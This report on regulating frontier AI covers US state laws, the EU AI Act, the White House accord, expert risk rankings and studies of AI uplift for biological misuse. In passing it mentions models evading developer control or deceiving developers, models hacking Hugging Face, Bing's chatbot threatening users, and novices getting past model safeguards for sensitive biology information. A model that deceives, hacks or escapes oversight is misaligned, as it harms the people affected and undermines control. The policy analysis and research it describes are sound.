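# Which areas of advanced AI most need regulation, and how to rank them

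## What the law already requires of advanced AI

Laws regulating advanced AI are new and cover the most capable general-purpose models and the companies that build them. The European Union passed the first broad statute in 2024. California followed with a narrower one in 2025, and New York and Illinois have since enacted their own. The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments.

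These rules all cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, businesses reuse a single frontier model across many applications, so a flaw in the model can appear in many places at once.

A developer builds such a model in stages. It first feeds vast amounts of text, code and images through a network whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training program changes those numbers until the network predicts the data well. The developer then trains the model further on examples of good answers, and on tasks where the program reinforces whatever earned a high score. Engineers count the computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Several laws use the total as a rough proxy for ability, because nobody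 can yet tell what a model can do from its weights. Developers learn this by testing the model, and they often keep learning after release.

Most leading American developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface, which lets them filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Others publish the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer can no longer recall it or enforce safeguards on it. In both cases, the company's staff have usually used the model to write code and run experiments before its public release. A rule that takes effect only at release comes too late for anything that goes wrong during those weeks or months of internal use.

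Legislators have to choose which of the resulting risks to address first, partly because they have little time and agree on little. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described Congress in September 2026 as at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. A legislature that spends two years on a bill may end up regulating the previous generation of models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's law, calls this an evidence dilemma, because early rules may entrench the wrong policy while late ones leave people exposed in the meantime.

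Expert staff are scarce too. As a small illustration, one contributor to that Carnegie report has since joined the California office that receives AI incident reports, while two others have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What a rule can attach to

A rule can apply to an AI model or to a particular use of AI, and that choice decides much of what the rule can cover. California, for example, requires a published report with each new frontier model, regardless of how customers later use it. The EU AI Act, by contrast, sets special requirements for software used to screen job applicants, even if the underlying model is small and old.

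Other rules apply to companies. California, for example, requires developers above a certain revenue to maintain a safety framework, a document that states which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The last option is to regulate the development process. California's large developers must regularly assess the risks of using their own models internally, which catches some dangers before there is a product to regulate.

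These choices matter for a ranking because rules on uses and rules on models each address some risks poorly. If a model escapes its developer's control during testing, a rule on uses does little because no customer is using the model. Rules on models do little to stop a government from misusing an ordinary one.

### The state laws

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is the template for the other state laws. Its text, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), centers on catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading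 its developer's control.

Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework, review it every year and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets its danger thresholds, secures its model weights and uses outside assessors. The law lets the company choose its own limits, and the state can then fine it for breaking them. This keeps the rules current but also rewards developers for promising less.

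A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement when it releases a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use of its models. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) notes that the law also protects whistleblowers.

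Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, a large developer faces a modest penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

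New York's RAISE Act went through the legislature in a similar way. The original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law and defines catastrophic risk in the same way, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

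New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law in its reporting deadline and its supervision of developers. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, which the law firm Wiley singled out as a marked departure from California in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must also file a statement of identity and ownership with the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of its costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

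A new office in that department will assess the developers and report each year, Government Technology reported. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says the office can also write its own rules. This power may prove the most useful part of the Act, because the office can adjust some details without waiting for the legislature. The office and the state attorney general share enforcement, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, The Paypers reported in November 2026, and $3 million for later ones, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

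Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027, resembles the California and New York statutes but also requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028. No other state had required one, according to Morrison Foerster's July 2026 briefing *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Until those audits begin, state officials will rely mostly on companies' own reports.

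### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers far more than frontier models, but one part applies to what it calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, which tries to provoke dangerous behavior. Providers must also reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the supervisory body within the European Commission. Article 53 also requires them to document their models and publish a summary of the training data.

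In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that adds detail to the Act. It names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also defines "undue delay" with fixed deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

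These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Providers of models that were on the market before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to fine providers on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 it proposed postponing other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but the proposal did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

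| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Publish | Safety framework; report with each new model | Same as California | Summary of training data |
| File with authorities | Summary of internal-use risks, normally every three months | Statement of identity and ownership | Notice within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold |
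| Report incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Not required, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The last row shows the widest difference. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion in Europe and $1 million per violation in California, or 0.002% of revenue. California can fine a company for several violations, and bad publicity may hurt more than either fine, but a $1 million fine alone would give a developer little reason to delay a launch.

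### The White House accord

Federal policy relies on developers' promises. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. Participation is voluntary, and the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

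On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The White House has since listed SpaceX in xAI's place. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company promised four layers of control. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behavior, and an internal team checks that those controls work. An outside auditor tests them again, and an independent board committee receives the results.

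The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim" to hold the board committee's review by the same day, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditor has no binding deadline for finishing its work.

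A company that misses one of these deadlines faces no clear penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Trump called the accord "morally binding." SB 53 may provide one indirect means of enforcement, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a frontier developer manages catastrophic risk. A large developer could therefore be liable in California if it missed a deadline and claimed to have met it, but not if it admitted missing it.

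The accord may still lead to binding rules, since its text allows for later "laws or regulations." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls that reference vague, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the accord as only "a start." In mid-October the task force began a 120-day policy review, which is due to end around mid-February 2027. It commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability," in effect a first federal shortlist, but discussed no new rules at its first meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

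### What these rules leave uncovered

The ranking should account for gaps in existing law as well as danger. Otherwise, a legislator might spend a session strengthening existing rules while a somewhat smaller danger has none.

Ordinary law fills some of the gaps in AI regulation. Duball reported that plaintiffs have brought a class action against OpenAI under California's computer-fraud statute after its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Such lawsuits can compensate victims and may make companies more careful, but they begin after the damage has occurred.

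The specialized state laws cover less cyber risk than their purpose suggests. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts toward catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight," and New York's definition is the same. An attack on a power grid would seem to fall outside both definitions if a criminal directed the model step by step. A thousand small thefts that together cost more than $1 billion would also seem to fall outside them, because the damage must come from a single incident.

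Reporting requirements for near misses are also weak. California requires a report of stolen model weights or loss of control of a model only if death or injury results. If a model breaks into another company's systems and hurts nobody, a report is required only in narrow circumstances, chiefly if the model deceived its own developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, but California's emergency office may never hear about those involving AI.

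The law regulates development inside AI companies even more lightly. No American law sets a minimum safety standard for models or lets an official halt a training run or a release. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but that power applies to models on the EU market. None of these laws limits how quickly a company may use AI to build better AI, and Ziosi and colleagues list this use of AI among the problems California has yet to address.

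The laws also have gaps for smaller companies and governments. The penalty clause in California's SB 53 applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause for failing to do so. In the bill's opening findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies or models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. Governments are largely exempt. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. As a result, neither law covers most uses of AI in autonomous weapons or by officials to entrench their own power.

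Harm that builds up slowly in one person at a time, such as a teenager's dependence on a companion chatbot, never reaches a threshold of 50 casualties in a single incident. Separate state laws on chatbots address part of that problem.

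## Choosing the criteria for a ranking

A gap in the law is only one reason to act. Legislators also need to know how much harm it could allow and whether a statute would prevent any of that harm. Six criteria cover most of what they need to consider.

The size of the harm means the deaths, injuries, financial losses and damage to rights or institutions that a danger would cause if it materialized. Its probability is the chance that the harm occurs within a stated period. Both figures are hard to interpret without a definition of the harm being estimated. An incident that kills 60 people can count as catastrophic under California's law, while in one well-known forecasting tournament the word applied only to events that kill roughly 800 million.

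Speed and reversibility describe how long people have to respond and whether they can repair the damage. If hiring software discriminates, a regulator can wait for complaints and then make the employer fix it and compensate the applicants. But a regulator can't recall the weights of a dangerous model once a developer has published them.

The gap in existing law is the part of the harm that current rules would not prevent. The share a rule could prevent is the fraction of that remaining harm it would stop in practice, after allowing for evasion, weak enforcement and developers in other countries. The burden of a rule includes companies' compliance work, the regulator's staff, useful products that arrive late or never, and legislative time taken from other bills.

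A simple formula combines most of these:

value of a rule = probability × size of harm × share prevented ÷ cost

Gaps in existing law affect the share of harm a rule is credited with preventing, since that share excludes harm existing law would have stopped anyway. The speed and reversibility of the harm mainly affect when to regulate. Waiting a year for better evidence loses little if the harm is slow and repairable, but if it is sudden and permanent, a rule adopted after the first disaster is too late to prevent or repair it.

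Ranking by danger can give a very different order from ranking by the value of regulating. Suppose one danger has a 10% chance of causing $100 billion in losses, and a $1 billion rule would prevent 5% of them. The expected loss is $10 billion, but the rule saves only $500 million, half of what it costs. Suppose another danger has a 50% chance of causing $4 billion in losses, and a $100 million rule would prevent half of them. The expected loss is $2 billion, and the rule saves $1 billion, ten times its cost. The first danger is five times worse, which is a good reason to look for a better rule against it, but the $1 billion rule should not pass in its current form.

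Dividing by cost favors small, cheap measures. A rule that costs $1 million and prevents $20 million in losses scores twice as high as one that costs $1 billion and prevents $10 billion, although the bigger rule does hundreds of times more good. A legislature that can pass only a few bills should also consider net benefit. The formula also multiplies errors, so if the estimates of probability, harm and share prevented could each be wrong by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of 27. The formula is therefore better for showing where two people disagree than for producing a reliable number.

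### What 272 experts judged most dangerous

Much official guidance ranks risks by danger alone. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the international standard ISO 31000 advises organizations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then spend effort in proportion to expected harm. The paper reports one of the few systematic attempts to compare AI risks with one another.

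The study used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and, between rounds, sees an anonymous summary of everyone's ratings and reasons. Panelists can then correct a misunderstanding or change their minds without deferring to the most eminent member. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The largest group came from universities, and nine panelists worked at frontier AI companies.

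The survey covered 24 risks, taken from a taxonomy that condenses 1,725 entries in 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ran from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of severity over the following five years. The scale had anchors for ten areas of harm, including these:

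| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
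| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

In this study, an expert could rate an incident as a catastrophe based on any of the ten areas, even if nobody died. But the threshold for deaths is far higher than the one in state law, and 60 deaths would count only as "substantial".

The experts estimated severity under two scenarios. In "business as usual," organizations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations," they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers kept that description short because a specific budget might have anchored the experts on a number that meant little to them. As a result, one expert may have pictured tougher testing rules and another an international treaty.

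These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
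| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities of the AI itself, such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying itself, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or the system's own misdirected behavior. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to cause mass harm. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between companies or states that pushes them to release unsafe systems. "Power centralization" includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. "False information" covers errors that AI systems spread unintentionally.

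The mean severities barely differ, partly because each step up the scale usually means about a hundred times more money, but the average counts every step equally. This hides much of the difference between a bad outcome and a disastrous one. The probability of catastrophe is more useful for a legislature worried about disasters, but its intervals overlap so much that the order of the first four is uncertain.

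The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

### Reordering the same risks

The two scenarios allow a rough comparison between how dangerous a risk is and how much acting on it would help. The table below lists the four risks from the top five with the highest probability of catastrophe, plus AI misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals that conflict with people's. The starting figure for misalignment, about 17%, is the 9% that remained plus the reported fall of 8 points.

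| Risk | No new mitigation | Pragmatic mitigation | Fall in percentage points | Share of the probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 | about 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 58% |

Competitive dynamics ranks last of these five by danger, roughly level with misalignment. It rises to joint first with dangerous capabilities when the five are ranked by how far the probability falls, and power centralization drops from third to last. In the formula, this fall is the probability multiplied by the share prevented, with the size of harm fixed at the catastrophic level. One legislator could therefore use the same data to put weapons ahead of the race between developers, and another could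 use it to do the reverse.

Saeri and colleagues warn against reading too much into these falls. A large fall may mean that the experts consider a risk tractable, that work on it has already begun, or only that the risk started higher and had further to drop. The study cannot separate these explanations.

The last column offers a partial check. If a high starting point fully explained the differences in percentage points, each risk should lose about the same proportion of its probability. Four do, losing 39% to 47%, so we can learn little about tractability from the percentage-point differences among them. Competitive dynamics loses 58%, which is some evidence that the experts think the race is unusually responsive to action, although the intervals are wide enough that the gap could be due to chance.

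The study is weaker evidence for a statute, because its mitigation scenario combined everything that companies and governments might do, and nobody estimated what a law alone would add. The scenario also assumed that these efforts were cost-effective, so it provides no cost estimate for the bottom of the formula. The study's summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" and require mitigation. That is a good argument for urgency, but it doesn't show which rule would work. Readers who want to try other orderings can use MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an online tool that shows how each risk changes under mitigation.

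Accounting for existing law changes the ranking again. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort 684 federal AI documents from January 2020 to January 2026 by the same 24 risks. A document gave a risk "good coverage" if it described specific measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

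Of the 112 documents that mentioned weapons and cyberattacks, 48 met that standard. The same was true of 40 of the 123 that mentioned dangerous capabilities, 41 of 251 for competitive dynamics, 10 of 38 for misalignment and 1 of 21 for power centralization. On this criterion, power centralization regains some of the priority it lost when the ranking switched to tractability.

These counts measure how much attention a risk gets more than how well the law protects against it. They include bills that never passed and leave out general laws, such as antitrust statutes, that bear directly on concentrated corporate power. They also leave out state laws and stop before the White House accord. Hung and colleagues say that thin coverage does not show that a risk lacks adequate rules. A legislator can use the counts to decide where to look for a gap, but has to read the law to find out whether one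 exists.

### How far to trust the expert numbers

The study's categories do not match the choices a legislature faces. A biological weapon, an attack on a power grid and an autonomous drone all fall under "weapons and cyberattacks," so legislators cannot use the panel's 21.0% to rank them against each other. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a pathogen belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, so adding the two figures counts some disasters twice.

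The probabilities are hard to take literally. If the 18 most dangerous risks were independent, a 10% chance for each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues caution against this inference because the outcomes are probably correlated and they never asked the panel about the combined risk. They describe the figures as summaries of what the panel believed, not calibrated against real events. The confidence intervals estimate how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how wrong such experts might be as a group.

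The scale also introduces distortions. Setting the catastrophic level at 1 million deaths or $100 billion implies a value of $100,000 per life, far below the values governments use in safety regulation. Experts may have found a large financial loss much easier to imagine than a million deaths, which would inflate the figures for risks such as cyberattacks. The financial scale also has no level for a $50 billion loss, because the researchers raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after pilot testers pointed out that some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. For political harm, the study acknowledges that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

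The results also depend on who answered. The team invited 826 experts, directly or by referral, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others nominated themselves through a public form. Both routes probably favored people already worried about AI, and each panelist then rated the areas they had chosen to work on. About 79% of the panelists came from Europe or North America.

The forecasting tournaments that the study cites put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below the panel's 21.5% for its worst category. Most of that gap may come from the definition, since the tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths. Estimates also vary with the type of forecaster. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports results from a 2022 tournament that asked about catastrophes from nuclear war, disease, AI and other causes by 2100. The median specialist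 put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of short-term prediction, put them at 9% and 1%.

The lower figures are not necessarily the right ones. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organized the tournament, has since checked 38 questions with known answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. AI achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Accuracy on short-term questions also had no clear relation to views on long-term risk, so we can't yet use forecasters' records to decide whose estimate of catastrophe to trust.

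Severity scores can miss things that experts care about. Saeri and colleagues separately showed the whole panel all 24 risks and asked each person to choose up to three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8%, and power centralization second, chosen by 23.5%. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth, but only 20th by severity. Heavy news coverage may have drawn more attention to it among people outside the field. Alternatively, the severity scale may not capture small harms to millions of people well. A ranking based only on the probability of catastrophe will put such harms near the bottom whatever the evidence, so a legislature should decide in advance how much weight to give them.

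The study still shows which dangers a broad panel considered serious, and it supports the claim that their order changes with the question asked. But it cannot support a ranking that depends on a gap of two or three percentage points.

### How much evidence should come first

Some people think legislators should wait because the numbers are weak. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier models, in September 2024, saying that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them against.

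A narrower version of the argument concerns marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with search engines and ordinary software. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to understand marginal risk before they depart from existing rules. Seventeen researchers made the related argument in 2024 that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting a policy that commits them heavily.

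*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these statements and argues that so high a bar would make good evidence harder to get. It first argues that existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published an explanation of what had gone wrong. Researchers study what they can measure, and many have received money from the companies that a law would regulate. New kinds of disaster also leave no record until they happen, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it.

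They also describe how tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research, and they note that five of the 17 researchers had industry ties that the 2024 article did not disclose. The undisclosed ties are a reason to read such articles carefully, but they don't refute the argument, which several people without such ties also make.

The most useful contribution from Casper and colleagues is a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, for example by restricting the release of a certain kind of model. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models or report incidents. In the food industry, ingredient bans are substantive rules and nutrition label requirements are process rules. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing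 substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including outside risk assessments, security documentation and protection for whistleblowers.

An obvious objection is that 15 sets of paperwork are a burden. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers had already promised to do the most expensive parts. But a rule that requires what companies already do prevents little extra harm unless they would otherwise stop. Their better argument is that companies have an incentive to leave risks unrecorded, and a duty to document those risks removes that option. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because a plaintiff may later use the documents in court.

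The other reply is that disclosure rules lead to heavier regulation. They may, but only if the disclosures persuade legislators that a problem exists, and the regulation would then be based on the evidence the skeptics asked for.

After his veto, Newsom asked three academic leaders for advice on governing AI, which led to Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Rishi Bommasani had also led the 2024 article, and the new report keeps its emphasis on marginal risk. But the report says legislators may treat historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, as well as observed harm. As an example, it notes that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without seeing one explode.

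The analogy is limited because physicists can calculate an explosion from well-tested theory, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how an advanced AI system will behave. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge this difference by separating established harms, such as scams, privacy violations and biased systems, from AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, for which they call the evidence growing but unclear. They report that some experts expect society-wide harm within months, while others think it is decades away. Even so, they found that evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown between their draft in March 2025 and the final version in June.

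The report recommends requiring more transparency, outside testing and incident reporting, a position close to that of its critics. The state laws took the same approach. California's safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections are nearly all process rules, as are New York's reporting duties and the audits in Illinois. The dispute is now about substantive rules, such as a power to stop a release or limit how fast companies may build stronger models.

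Legislators weighing such rules face the evidence dilemma again, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report to help them with it. The criteria help legislators decide whether to risk acting too early or too late. A cheap rule that is easy to repeal needs only a plausible account of how the harm would happen. An expensive or lasting rule needs stronger evidence, unless the harm would be sudden and permanent, because then the strongest evidence would come too late to use. For such harms, legislators have to rely on test results and near misses, and the state laws still require few reports of near misses.

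## Biological misuse

Biological weapons appear on most official lists of AI dangers, including California's definition of catastrophic risk and the EU's code of practice. The concern is that AI could enable someone to make or spread a dangerous pathogen. Such an attack would rank high on size of harm and on irreversibility, because a contagious virus keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped. Its probability is much harder to judge. It depends largely on uplift, meaning how much better people do with an AI model than with their other tools, and researchers have only recently measured uplift in a laboratory at any significant scale.

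### How AI could help an attacker

A novice who tries to learn laboratory work from the internet has to sort through contradictory instructions, and a website can't answer questions when an experiment fails. Anthropic argues that a sufficiently advanced model could help with both problems and pass on practical knowledge that is otherwise hard to find.

Experts could gain in other ways. A trained virologist may lack skill in programming or data analysis, which a model can partly supply. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, experts can also use AI agents to test and refine far more designs than before. There are far fewer experts than novices, but experts start much closer to being able to do serious harm.

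Biological design tools are AI models trained on proteins or DNA instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them to predict how a molecule will behave or to propose new ones. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that one such tool, RFdiffusion3, runs about ten times faster than its predecessor. The University of Washington released it as open-source software in December 2025. NTI also reports that these models still struggle to predict how mutations will affect viruses. Using the tools used to require specialist training, but GovAI finds that general-purpose agents can now do some design work by themselves, which opens the tools to more people.

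Much of the difficulty of a biological attack is physical. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work, and has to carry out experiments by hand and notice when they have gone wrong. The attacker also has to make enough of the agent and spread it effectively, and risks getting caught at every step.

### Test scores and a laboratory trial

Models have outscored human experts on written virology tests since early 2025. The best known, the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of practical questions about laboratory methods and failed experiments, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared 13 models in November. The Beam model answered 52% of the questions correctly,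 while human experts answered 21.1% correctly. On a companion test about human pathogens, all 13 models beat the experts' score of 31%.

These comparisons somewhat favor the models, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues as they would in a real laboratory.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested people instead of models alone. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several AI models, while others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting all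 the help the models could give. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The laboratory result looks very different. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to the leading AI models of mid-2025. The rest had the internet without AI. The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a safe stand-in. The developers had switched off the models' safety filters, so refusals by those filters cannot explain the result.

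Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and they got further through most of the procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

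### Why both results can be true

The virology tests and the trial measured different things. The tests check whether a model can answer questions that experts have written in technical language. A novice in a laboratory has to know what to ask, spot wrong answers and carry out the correct steps by hand. A model can therefore do very well on the tests and still be of little use to a novice who lacks these skills.

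The trial was also too small to rule out a large effect. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The result for the core tasks is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but that is not enough to conclude that AI does not help.

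A reanalysis in November 2026 suggests that some of the failures came from bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts for one task, which began with a planning step on the computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting that step right, but only 29 of them had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve of the 56 finished the task, so the success rate at the bench rises from 21% to as much as 41% if we count only those 29. This weakens the original evidence that hands-on skill was the main obstacle.

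Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, so a new trial might find more uplift. The 41% figure warrants some caution because people who planned well may also have been better at hands-on work. It covers only the group with AI, so it doesn't measure how much AI added. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, took part in the computer study and carried out this reanalysis with the think tank RAND, so independent teams should repeat both.

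The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert at some DNA design and laboratory automation tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a piece of laboratory DNA from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

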